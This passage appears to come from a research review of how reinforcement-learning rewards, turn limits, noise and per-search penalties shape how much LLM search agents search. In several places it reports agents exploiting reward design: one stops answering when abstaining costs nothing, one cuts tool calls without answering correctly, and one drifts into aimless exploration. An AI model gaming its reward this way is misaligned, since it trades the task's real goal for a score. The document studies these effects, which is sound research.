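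Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a 7B model, where F1 led to longer responses than exact match did. That model searched little at first, so it had more to gain from adding searches than from finishing sooner. Xu and colleagues found that their F1 agent sometimes stopped answering altogether, because a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. They fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for giving no answer and 0.1 for making no search. Even rewards that score only the answer therefore have no fixed effect on the number of searches.

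### How much growth the outcome reward explains

If a rise in searching comes from the outcome reward, it should appear without any bonus for searching, persist when the algorithm changes, and bring more correct answers. The extra searches that the REINFORCE and GRPO agents made on questions requiring several facts come closest to meeting these conditions. Both agents learned to make these searches with exact match as the only reward, and skipped them when one fact was enough.

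The moderate rise in calls by the Salesforce agents is probably also mostly due to the outcome reward, since their scores improved as the calls increased. The evidence is weaker here because their reports were rewarded for more than correctness and because the size of the rise depended heavily on the loss. The much steeper rise without the division can't be attributed to the reward, which fell as the calls increased. Most of the growth in the second stage of Fathom-DeepResearch can't be attributed to the outcome reward either, because the agent earned credit for new searches.

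The outcome reward is plausibly the main cause of the much larger counts, such as ASearcher's maximum of about 40 calls. That agent earned no bonus for searching, and forcing it to search for longer made it more accurate. But those results come from one training algorithm, and the Salesforce experiment shows how much a single term in the loss can change the number of calls. Training the same agent with a different loss would show how many of the 40 calls are due to the reward.

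## Experiments that change the questions, the search engine or the limits

Agents trained on live search tend to search more than agents trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Live results are noisier, and teams that move to live search usually also choose harder questions and allow longer rollouts. Any of these differences could raise the number of searches, though some developers credit the live web.

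### DeepDiver

Shi, Tan and colleagues at Huawei argue in *Pangu DeepDiver* (2025) that Wikipedia is too clean for training, because its pages rarely conflict and a strong model often knows the answers already. They trained two 7B models, Huawei's Pangu-7B-Reasoner and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a live Chinese search engine and called the resulting agents DeepDiver.

Shi and colleagues built a question set, WebPuzzle, from web pages and Wikipedia. One question asks what an adult 125 cm tall would pay for a Halloween night ticket at a Shenzhen amusement park. Others are riddles that describe a person or product in vague terms. To grade difficulty, they had DeepSeek-R1 try each question four times. Of the 7,000 questions they selected, it answered only 200 correctly on all four tries.

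Both models first imitated DeepSeek-R1's rollouts on 2,000 of these questions and some other material. They then trained with GRPO on the remaining 5,000, with at most seven search rounds per rollout and up to five queries per round. The Pangu model's results on WebPuzzle and three other question sets were:

| Questions | Rounds, prompted only | Rounds, after imitation | Rounds, after reinforcement learning | Accuracy, after imitation | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning |
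|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle | 3.80 | 1.84 | 2.89 | 30.3% | 38.1% |
| FRAMES | 2.09 | 1.84 | 3.05 | 38.4% | 52.3% |
| Bamboogle | 2.41 | 1.49 | 2.72 | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| C-SimpleQA | 1.87 | 1.37 | 2.61 | 78.1% | 83.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of search rounds on every set. On WebPuzzle, however, imitation training had first halved the number that the original model used with prompting alone, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed that drop. The finished agent searched more than the imitation-trained model but still used about a quarter fewer rounds than the original.

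Hard questions alone did not cause the rise. Shi and colleagues trained another copy of the Pangu model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on the reinforcement learning questions as well, and it averaged only 1.77 rounds on WebPuzzle.

In addition to the score for the answer, each successful rollout that searched earned an extra 1.0 if no rollout without a search got the question right. So, strictly speaking, the growth in searching can't be credited to answer rewards alone.

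The bonus may have made little difference, though. It applies only when every correct rollout in the group used search, so every correct rollout receives it. Suppose 4 of the 14 rollouts for a question are correct. Without the bonus, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.58 for the correct rollouts and −0.63 for the others. With the bonus, the rewards are 2 and 0. This doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. The bonus can still give correctness more weight relative to the separate format reward. But it is the same for one search as for ten, so it gives no direct incentive to add a third round.

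### Similar growth on easier and harder questions

Reinforcement learning seems to have made DeepDiver search more on both easier and harder questions, without making it much more sensitive to difficulty. The Qwen version averaged 2.34 search rounds on the easier WebPuzzle questions and 2.60 on the harder ones. A Qwen model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.62 and 1.83, so DeepDiver made 0.72 more rounds on the easier questions and 0.77 more on the harder ones. These figures only weakly support Shi and colleagues' claim that DeepDiver learned "search intensity scaling", meaning that it searches more when a question requires it.

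The extra searches on easier questions may still have been useful. "Easier" means easier for DeepSeek-R1, which is about a hundred times larger than DeepDiver and has far more knowledge. DeepDiver got only 55.6% of these questions right, though that was 10 points better than the imitating model. In one riddle about a racing driver, DeepSeek-R1 had the right name, Daniil Kvyat, among its candidates in the first round. DeepDiver did not have the name at first and needed 12 queries over three rounds.

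C-SimpleQA is a better test for unneeded searching because its questions are simpler. On it, the Pangu agent's rounds nearly doubled, from 1.37 to 2.61, and its accuracy rose by 5.6 points. On FRAMES, where questions combine several facts, the agent added a similar number of rounds and its accuracy rose by 13.9 points. The added searches probably helped less on the simple questions, although the agent may also have improved in other ways.

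Shi and colleagues also compared the Qwen version with two earlier agents, using English questions and the same English search engine for all three. R1-Searcher is Song and colleagues' agent. DeepResearcher comes from another team that trained on live search. Each cell gives the average number of queries, then accuracy:

| Agent | WebPuzzle in English | FRAMES | Bamboogle | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
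| R1-Searcher | 1.9; 13.7% | 1.9; 25.3% | 2.0; 46.7% | 2.3; 57.9% |
| DeepResearcher | 7.5; 15.0% | 7.2; 33.6% | 7.1; 53.9% | 4.4; 56.6% |
| DeepDiver | 14.7; 26.1% | 14.2; 32.0% | 9.1; 56.8% | 10.4; 58.4% |

On WebPuzzle, DeepDiver sent many queries and also had a large advantage in accuracy. On HotpotQA, it sent more than four times as many queries as R1-Searcher, but its accuracy was only half a point higher. The accuracy figures are averages across three judges, one from each project, and the judges' results differ a lot. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver scored 11 points lower than R1-Searcher with R1-Searcher's judge, but 8 points higher with its own.

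Part of DeepDiver's high query count may come from imitation. On a sample of 25 WebPuzzle questions, it averaged 10.69 queries in 2.68 rounds, or about four per round. DeepSeek-R1 and the model trained only to imitate it both sent about 3.8 per round. Reinforcement learning mostly added more rounds of about the same size.

Five people who tried the same 25 questions averaged 6.16 queries and got 44.0% right, against DeepDiver's 40.0%, a difference of one question. The people opened 9.28 pages per question, whereas DeepDiver received only the top two results for each query, so a person could get more out of one search. The imitating model reached 38.7% with 6.79 queries, so DeepDiver's extra queries improved accuracy very little on this sample, though 25 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

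DeepDiver also searched more than the imitating model on a task it had not been trained on, writing long answers to open questions. It sent 10.54 queries, compared with 7.39 for the imitating model. It also scored higher on a set of sub-questions about each topic, 32.7% against 23.3%, but its answers were more than three times as long, which gave them more chances to cover a sub-question. These results are evidence that the searching generalizes, but not that it goes beyond what the task needs, because more research is a sensible response to such a task.

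DeepDiver also shows signs of following a fixed routine. A language model counted how often each agent checked facts or filtered out irrelevant material. DeepDiver did this 1.72 times per rollout on the English WebPuzzle and nearly as often, 1.54 times, on HotpotQA, although WebPuzzle was much harder for it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it over-searches, even on simple tasks. Since easy questions made up only 3% of the selected set, an agent that always checked thoroughly would have lost almost nothing in training. We would expect a habit formed on hard questions to lead to over-searching on HotpotQA, even without a broader wish to gather information.

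### Live search with Wikipedia questions

Shi and colleagues attribute the other two agents' lower query counts to their cleaner training environments. This is only partly right for DeepResearcher. Its questions came from standard question sets, many of them based on Wikipedia, but Zheng, Fu and colleagues trained it on the open web (*DeepResearcher*, 2025).

Doing so took a good deal of engineering. Each training step ran 16 rollouts on each of 256 questions, and all 4,096 could send requests at about the same time. Zheng and colleagues spread the requests over 50 servers and retried those that failed because of rate limits or websites that block automated visitors. An agent that repeated a query within seven days got the stored results. A separate reading agent went through each chosen page in segments, passed on what was relevant, and stopped reading if the page's opening looked unpromising.

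The model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with at most ten tool calls per rollout. The reward was word-overlap F1, or −1 for bad format, with no bonus for searching. Zheng and colleagues removed every question that the untrained model answered correctly without searching at least once in ten attempts. Three quarters of the remaining 80,000 questions came from datasets whose questions were designed to require several facts.

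During training, tool calls rose for questions at every "hop" count, which is the number of facts an agent has to find and connect. After step 34, they kept rising only for four-hop questions. This looks more like adjustment to the task than DeepDiver's nearly even increase does. Some of the rise on questions with fewer hops could be unneeded checking. In one printed rollout, the agent finds the answer with its first tool call and then makes more calls to verify it.

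DeepResearcher and DeepDiver were both trained with live search, but DeepDiver sent about twice as many queries on the same English WebPuzzle questions, so live access can't explain the difference. The more likely causes are that DeepDiver was trained on harder questions and sends about four queries at once. Live access could explain why DeepResearcher searched more than R1-Searcher, but they also differ in their questions and training methods.

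### Making the search results worse

The most obvious reason the live web might increase searching is noise, since an agent that gets a useless page has to try again. But noise also changes how much accuracy each extra search adds. Suppose, as before, that an agent knows 40% of the answers and each search finds a missing answer 30% of the time. Going from one search to three raises its accuracy by 21 points, and going from five to ten raises it by 8. If noise cuts the success rate of each search to 15%, those gains become 14 and 15 points. So noise weakens the incentive to make the first few searches but strengthens the incentive to make many.

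Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, could control noise directly because they trained with a simulated search engine, which wrote five short documents for each query. A word in its prompt told it to make the documents "useful" or "noisy". It also saw the question and the correct answer, so it could write documents that contained what the agent needed. The probability of noisy documents at training step i of m was

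p_i = p_s + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) × (p_e − p_s)

where p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and end, and b is normally 4. Halfway through training, the fraction is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or one third. Two thirds of the increase in noise therefore comes in the second half.

Sun and colleagues plotted the number of turns for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The number first dropped sharply, as the model learned the correct format and stopped making redundant calls. Then turns and reward both rose steeply, and they leveled off while the search results kept getting worse.

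If noise had caused the growth, we would expect turns to keep rising, especially late in training. An agent that repeated a search until it got useful documents would need two attempts on average when half of the results are noisy and four when three quarters are. This agent seems to have coped differently, perhaps by reading the results more carefully or relying more on what it already knew. The steep rise came when searching began to help, which fits the simple explanation that the reward reinforces useful searches. However, this is only one small model, and it may not have been able to tell when a result was worth replacing.

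Sun and colleagues also trained agents with the noise fixed at 50%, which could have settled the matter, but they compared these agents with the others only by accuracy. It was one to two points lower than with gradually increasing noise.

They also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of live access, training the same 3B Qwen model on the same questions with F1 as the reward, once with live Google results and once with simulated ones. When both agents then used Google, the one trained on live results averaged 32.8% and the one trained on simulated results averaged 34.5%. This comparison again covers rewards and accuracy but not the number of searches, so it doesn't show whether live search makes agents search more.

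### Limits on turns

The effect of limits is much clearer. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to complete tasks on websites. The agent could click, type, scroll, go back, use a search engine or stop. It earned 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Shen and colleagues trained versions that differed in how many steps each rollout could contain:

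| Step limit in training | Steps taken as training went on | Success, WebVoyager | Success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Always 10 | Fell throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Always 30 | Rose steeply | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | Fell, then rose | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The trends in steps come from held-out tasks in WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites. With the same starting model and reward, the number of steps fell under one limit and rose under another. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit during training, the number of steps started to rise once the limit neared its maximum. Steps include clicks and scrolling, but web searches and returns to earlier pages followed the same pattern as the total.

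The agent trained with a constant limit of 30 performed worse on WebVoyager than the untrained model. Shen and colleagues say it drifted into aimless exploration. In an earlier experiment with a limit of 20, they read the rollouts and found that the agent had learned to associate going back and trying random links with success.

Their training method helps to explain this. It trains the model to imitate its successful rollouts, including those in which the agent wandered for 25 steps before succeeding. Their formula also sums the loss over all the steps of a rollout, so a success with 30 steps counts three times as much as one with 10. The same would have been true in the Salesforce experiment without the division by length. Failed rollouts are left out of training, so nothing discourages long ones. GRPO does penalize failures, so the same limits might have a milder effect under it.

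With a limit of 10, a rollout can succeed only if it is short, so the model imitates short rollouts. That keeps it from learning to wander, but it may also learn to give up early. Gradually raising the limit lets the agent learn efficient routes first. When the agent trained this way had to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews, it went back to the listings twice, after a pop-up blocked one recipe and another gave no temperature. To find the top trending machine learning project on GitHub, it went straight to the relevant menu.

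The agent did not always adjust so well. On the GitHub tasks as a whole, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the agent limited to 10 steps. Shen and colleagues found that it sometimes left a site to search Bing when the site's own filters would have worked, and that it returned to Bing to recover from all kinds of errors. It kept searching when searching was no longer useful, which lowered its reward.

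### Limits on context

The length of an agent's context can also limit how many turns it takes. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) reports that agents typically fill a context of 32,000 tokens after 10 to 15 turns. Even with 128,000 tokens, most failures happened when the context ran out. An agent with a high turn limit may therefore run out of context well before reaching it.

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) compares training runs of Alibaba's agent with contexts of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. Reward rose steadily in all three. The average response got longer with the 64,000-token context and clearly shorter with the 32,000-token one. Longer responses from search agents usually involve more tool calls, though the two measures are not the same.

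This comparison supports the idea that tight limits caused searching to fall in some earlier runs, such as the one in *LiteResearcher*. *LiteResearcher* changed the questions when it raised the limits, whereas the Tongyi runs examine the effect of the context limit.

A tight limit on output early in training can have lasting effects. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which studied models that write code, found that a small initial limit made their output shorter and less varied. Raising the limit later did not fully undo this, and models trained long enough under the small limit barely recovered.

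That seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' success in starting with a low limit, but they raised it quickly. In a small trial, their agent succeeded 32.3% of the time when they raised the limit by ten steps at each iteration, and 29.5% when they raised it by one. They suspect that the faster increase kept the agent from getting into the habit of always taking the shortest path.

Starting with a generous limit can waste compute. Long rollouts take a lot of it, and *Long-MDR* reports that agents make poor use of them early in training. Developers who want both efficiency and long searches therefore tend to raise the limit in stages. A curve from such a run partly reflects their schedule, and a late rise in tool calls may mean only that they have just raised the limit.

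### Training on stored copies of the web

If live web access during training itself caused agents to search more, agents trained on stored pages should search too little when they later use the live web. Two projects from 2026 trained agents on stored pages and then moved them to the live web, but neither trained a matching agent on live search for comparison.

Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, trained small Qwen3 models on ClueWeb22, a snapshot of the web, and tested them on live search. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. On seven question sets, reinforcement learning raised the 1.7B agent's average accuracy from 55.2% after imitation to 66.0%, and the 4B agent's from 64.1% to 71.3%. What they had learned on stored pages evidently worked on the live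 web. The 1.7B agent scored higher than DeepResearcher, a 7B model trained on live search, which averaged 61.8%, but the 1.7B agent started from a newer model and had imitated a stronger model.

During training on the snapshot, the agent searched differently depending on the kind of question. It took more turns when each search depended on the previous one, as in finding which game engine powers a strategy game to which the creator of Apache Spark once contributed. The agent has to identify the person, then the game, then the engine. It took fewer turns but sent more queries in each when the facts could be looked up independently, as in finding which of four rulers was youngest when first taking the throne. It had not been rewarded for searching in parallel. Learning what each kind of question requires would produce this difference, but a general push to gather more would not do so by itself.

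Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, trained an 8B agent to write research reports using stored copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers. With live Google tools, its average score on three report-writing benchmarks rose from 60.8 after imitation to 68.3 after reinforcement learning. A tenth of its reward was for making enough use of the search tools, so the reward for report quality would not be the only cause of any growth in its searching.

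There is little sign that agents need live access to search more, though it may have a small effect. Searching rose in Search-R1 and ReSearch on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and in ZeroSearch on simulated results. The limit on how much room an agent has is the best-supported influence, because changing it reversed the trend in two separate comparisons. Harder questions probably matter a great deal too, as DeepResearcher's continued rise on four-hop questions suggests. The evidence that noise increases searching is weaker, since turns leveled off in ZeroSearch just as noise was growing fastest.

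Live access may still matter indirectly. If a fixed collection doesn't contain the answer to a question, more searches won't find it, so an outcome reward can't reinforce searching longer. On the live web, the thirtieth search may still find the answer. Developers can therefore train on questions that take thirty searches to answer, provided they also give the agent enough turns and context.

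## Searches that were not needed, and training with a cost per search

Hard questions and generous limits account for much of the growth in searching, but an agent with good reasons to search a lot can still make searches it doesn't need. Researchers have tried to count them, and several teams have trained agents to avoid them by penalizing each search. How agents respond to the penalty gives some indication of why they were searching so much.

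### The fewest searches that suffice

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of searches six models made with the number they needed. Each model could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. When a model answered correctly, the researchers made it answer again after only some of its searches, or none, and counted the smallest number that still led to a correct answer as the number needed.

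| Model | Searches made | Fewest that sufficed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.958 | 0.518 | 84.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.455 | 0.256 | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.471 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.830 | 0.488 | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | 0.414 | 0.253 | 63.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.236 | 0.165 | 43.0% |

On average, the models made 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough. This is an excess of 70.5%, or about one unneeded search for every four questions.

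Half of the 1,188 questions have no proper answer. Examples include who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is when it is unclear whether Georgia means the country or the US state. The correct response is to abstain, for example by saying that nobody knows or by asking what the user means.

Xie and colleagues warn of several limits to the measure. It covers only questions the model got right, so it misses searches wasted on the others. It is based on the assumption that the model should have stopped as soon as it could answer correctly, but a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and new passages can change a right answer to a wrong one. The acceptable amount of searching also depends on the purpose. Someone doing legal research may want every relevant case, while someone chatting wants a quick reply.

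Luck can also greatly inflate the excess. The agent in the earlier example gives McComb a probability of 0.6 and Houston 0.4, and it gains from a search that names the right town 80% of the time. In 60% of the cases where the agent ends up right, the town is McComb, and the agent would have said so without searching. By this measure, it made one search per case when 0.4 on average would have been enough, an excess of 150%.

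The excess can't be attributed to reinforcement learning for search either. Xie and colleagues do not say which of the six models had such training, and none of the six is a dedicated search agent. They tested one such agent, o4-mini-deep-research, but not in this comparison. Llama-3.3-70B, a general chat model, had the largest excess. The reasoning model o4-mini had a smaller excess than GPT-4o-mini, a simpler model from the same company. Over-searching therefore seems to arise without special training in search.

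Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models over-search more, but they base this mainly on abstention and on tokens spent per correct response. The token measure includes reasoning, and even with no search tool, o4-mini spent about four times as many tokens per correct response as GPT-4o-mini.

### When extra searches do harm

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches that o4-mini was allowed from 0 to 19. As the limit rose, the share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly abstained fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. On answerable questions, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search and peaked at a limit of about seven. Averaged over both kinds of question, it was right 57.4% of the time with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. The number of tokens used per correct response, counting each search as 500 tokens, rose from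 722 to more than 9,000.

Search results may be why models that search abstain less often on unanswerable questions. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis without access to search, Kimi-K2 correctly replied that none exist, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. Only 13% to 22% of the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved passage indicated this, and less than 20% of the time when none did.

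These models evidently could not disregard misleading passages, as an ideal agent could. An unneeded search can therefore reduce an agent's reward even without a penalty for searching, but only if the training includes questions on which searching misleads the agent. Most search agents are trained only on questions that have an answer.

When Xie and colleagues told six models that a question might be unanswerable, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2% and tokens per correct response fell by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Some over-searching may therefore come from models assuming that every question has an answer.

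### Searching for what the model already knows

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their own agents, so their results are better evidence about reinforcement learning. They measured over-searching in two ways.

For the first measure, they find the questions that a model answers correctly with search turned off. They then turn search on and count how many of those questions the model searches on at least once.

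The second measure applies to individual searches within a rollout. The team gives the model each query as a standalone question and counts the search as redundant if the model's own answer agrees with what the search returned. This doesn't quite match their description of redundant searches as those made after the agent has enough evidence. If an agent already had the answer and then looked up an irrelevant fact it didn't know, this test would not count the search as redundant.

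In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues trained an agent with only an outcome reward. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and reached about 50%. Later they trained three models with GRPO and an outcome reward, and all three searched on 100% of the questions they could answer without searching. By the second measure, 13% to 16% of their searches were redundant. That figure is much lower than 100% partly because it is a share of all searches, and most questions required searching.

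In these training runs, the agents searched even on questions the model could already answer. Most published runs do not include a record of such searches.

But a model that would answer correctly without a search may still judge that it needs one. Wu (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that models are often wrong about whether they need a tool and whether it would help. Small programs that read a model's internal activity made these judgments more accurately, and using them to control tool calls improved the results of most of the open models. The models therefore seem to contain information about what they know that they do not fully use. A reward based only on the final answer does little to train them to use it, since searching to check a correct answer does not lower the reward.

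### How SAAS charges for searches

SAAS estimates how much searching each question needs and charges only for the excess. For every training question, the model makes eight attempts, four with search and four without. The results determine what a search costs:

| Result of the eight attempts | Conclusion | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct without search | No search needed | 0.05 for every search |
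| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | Search needed | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest in any correct attempt |
| Anything else | Unclear | None |

The penalty applies only if the answer is completely correct. An agent that gives the right answer after three searches gets a reward of 0.85 if the question needed no searches, and 0.95 if the shortest successful attempt took two.

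Tang and colleagues repeat this estimate throughout training because the model's knowledge changes. In their preliminary experiment, the share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they made the estimates only once, from the original model, a 3-billion-parameter agent reached 42.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the full method.

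Training has two stages. In the first, the agent earns only an outcome reward, and it learns to search and use what it finds. When its accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, a second stage adds penalties for searching. In this stage, the 3B agent's searches fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, while its F1 score dipped slightly and then held steady. When the penalties applied from the start, the agent made fewer searches (0.95 compared with 1.13), but its accuracy was only 40.9%.

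The finished agents searched much less than agents trained with GRPO on an outcome reward alone, and were slightly less accurate on average over seven question sets:

| Model | Searches, outcome reward only | Searches, SAAS | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Accuracy, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.26 | 1.13 | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.94 | 0.97 | 50.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 1.25 | 53.6% | 52.8% |

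The effect on accuracy varied by kind of question, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, where the untrained 7B model can answer more than half the questions without searching, the SAAS agent made 0.56 searches per question instead of 2.26 and was just as accurate. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its accuracy was 4.0 and 3.3 points lower, so some of the searches it skipped there were useful.

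The penalty for each search may not be the only reason the SAAS agent searched less. It had no search tool in half of its training attempts, so it also practiced answering from memory.

Tang and colleagues compared the 7B SAAS agent with four others. On questions that needed no search, SAAS searched 45.9% of the time, Search-R1 82.8%, StepSearch 99.9% and HiPRAG 100%. StepSearch, which trains an agent to plan its searches step by step, and HiPRAG, which gives a bonus for well-judged steps, were both attempts to make searching more efficient.

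The fourth agent was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating correct rollouts, some with searches and some without. It searched on 52.5% of the questions that needed no search, which is close to the figure for SAAS, but it was 3 points less accurate than SAAS overall. Training on correct rollouts without searches may have been enough to keep it from searching every time.

### Why a flat penalty failed

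When Tang and colleagues used a fixed penalty for searching, regardless of the question, the agent's searches fell sharply. It was less accurate than an agent trained on an outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. They think the agent had learned to avoid searches it needed.

This could happen because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a hard question, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, and gets it wrong every time. With only an outcome reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from these attempts. If each search carries a penalty of 0.05, the rewards are 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15, and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update then strongly favors guessing without searching, on the kind of question where the agent most needs to search.

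Lowering the penalty per search does not fix this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same four advantages. The problem can also reinforce itself, because an agent that searches less will have more questions on which every attempt fails, and on those questions it can learn only from the penalty.

This explanation assumes that the penalty also applied to wrong answers, which Tang and colleagues do not specify. Another project, Optimal Tool Calls (OTC), provides direct evidence for the explanation. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) first tried adding a reward for making fewer tool calls to the reward for correctness. The model increased its total reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

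### Multiplying by economy

Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by the reward for making few searches, so that a wrong answer earns nothing however few searches it took. In their PPO version, a correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. In their GRPO version, the reward depends on n, the fewest searches that any correct rollout has needed for that question. A correct rollout with m searches earns sin(πm / (m + n)). When n is 1, it earns 1 with one search, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three.

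They compared OTC with their own reproduction of Search-R1. With PPO, the results were:

| Model and questions | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, OTC | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 3.74 | 1.46 | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4.12 | 1.87 | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| 3B, Natural Questions | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
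| 3B, HotpotQA | 1.72 | 1.03 | 27.9% | 26.0% |

The 7B agent made fewer than half as many searches without becoming noticeably less accurate, and it improved on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not in its training data. The 3B agent had fewer unnecessary searches to cut, and it became less accurate. With GRPO, however, the 3B agent made fewer searches and became more accurate on both sets.

Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to use tools only when necessary, so the reward may not explain all of the reduction in searches. They call the habit of searching for everything "cognitive offloading", in which a model relies on tools and fails to develop its own reasoning. The shorter rollouts don't show whether reasoning improved, since an agent could also save searches by writing better queries. Wang and colleagues saw the PPO agent do this in one example, while the GRPO agent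 answered more from memory.

The loss of accuracy can be greater with other tools. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowered accuracy by as much as 14.2% when a small model solved mathematics problems by running code. The AdaTIR team rebuilt OTC because its code was not public, and they allowed only one call per problem. Their own method takes the difficulty of each problem into account. On AIME 24, a set of 30 competition problems, it cut calls by 44.4% while accuracy rose by 6.6 points, or about two problems.

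### Rewarding well-judged searches

A developer can also discourage unneeded searches without a penalty per search. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the agent write its rollout as separate steps, and they check each one during training. If a step includes a search, they have the model answer the query without searching, and a second model judges whether the answer matches what the agent concluded from the search. If it does, the search was unneeded. If a step has no search, they check it for factual or logical errors, which suggest that the agent should have searched.

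A correct, well-formed rollout receives a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to its share of good steps. A rollout with six useful searches can receive the same reward as a rollout with one, so the reward favors good judgment about when to search rather than fewer searches. In principle, an agent could raise its share of good steps by adding easy steps that need no search.

Wu and colleagues report that 2.3% of searches were unneeded, compared with more than 27% in earlier agents. Average accuracy was 65.4% for the 3B model and 67.2% for the 7B model. Searching too little was a bigger problem, since even in the best case, 29.0% of steps without a search contained an error.

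The figure of 2.3% is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' tests, in which HiPRAG searched on every question that the model could have answered alone. The two figures measure different things, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues also used a measure modeled on HiPRAG's own and found that 19.5% of the agent's searches were redundant. One team compared the model's answer with the agent's conclusion, while the other compared it with the retrieved text, and the teams may also have tested different versions of the agent. A low rate of over-searching on one team's test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another's.

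In *VideoSearcher*, Gao, Bao and colleagues (2026) reward the first few searches and penalize later ones. Their agent answers questions about videos by picking out frames and then searching the web with words or images. In a correct rollout, the first three useful searches of each kind add 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10 to a score for tool use. The fourth and fifth subtract 0.10 and 0.25, and each later one subtracts 0.60. Repeated and failed searches don't count.

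The penalties start to lower the score later than you would expect from these numbers, because the score is capped at 1 and selecting a single frame already gives 0.65. An agent that selects one frame and uses only text searches reaches the maximum with its first search, and its score doesn't fall until the fifth.

With this reward, the 8B agent answered 53% of the questions in a 100-question benchmark correctly, compared with 50% for a version that was rewarded for every valid call. It also did better on three other benchmarks. Gao, Bao and colleagues found that the agent still searched more than the untrained model, which is unsurprising because the reward gives credit for the first few searches.

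### Habit or free searches

The agents that Tang and colleagues trained on an outcome reward alone searched on every question they could have answered from memory. When training penalized unneeded searches, the three models made between 43% and 67% fewer searches and lost about one point of accuracy. We would expect this if the agents had searched so much mainly because searching carried no penalty. In the earlier numerical example, a penalty of 0.05 similarly cut the best number of searches to four.

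The penalty per search may even explain why the 7B SAAS agent lost four percentage points of accuracy on HotpotQA. The agent made about two fewer searches per question, which could reduce the penalty by up to 0.10 on each correct answer. Since a little over half its answers were correct, this reduction could outweigh the loss in accuracy.

The SAAS agents still searched on 46% to 61% of the questions they could answer alone. This may be sensible given the size of the search penalty, rather than a habit. SAAS treats a question as needing no search if the model gets it right in as few as two of four attempts. If the model is right half the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search, its average reward is 0.5 without searching and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 with one search, so it should search despite the penalty. Tang and colleagues did not report results for larger penalties, which would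 help to separate sensible caution from habit.

The fall in searching is only modest evidence against an acquisitive tendency, since a penalty would probably reduce searching whatever its cause. The small loss of accuracy is more informative because it shows that many of the searches, like some of MiroThinker's calls, had contributed little to correct answers. It doesn't show why the agent was inclined to make them.

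If an agent kept searching on questions it reliably answered from memory, even when the cost per search far exceeded any possible benefit, that would count against the view that the agents were simply responding to free searches. So would an agent that understood a newly announced cost per search but searched just as much. Xie and colleagues came closest to testing the second case when they changed their models' instructions, but they did not mention a cost, and their models were not dedicated search agents.

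After training with a penalty for each search, experimenters could also remove the penalty and continue training with an outcome reward alone. That reward doesn't encourage searches that don't improve accuracy, so if the agent resumed them, something else would have to be responsible. The cause might be an inclination to gather information, or a flaw in the loss like the one that probably led the Salesforce agent to repeat its calls.

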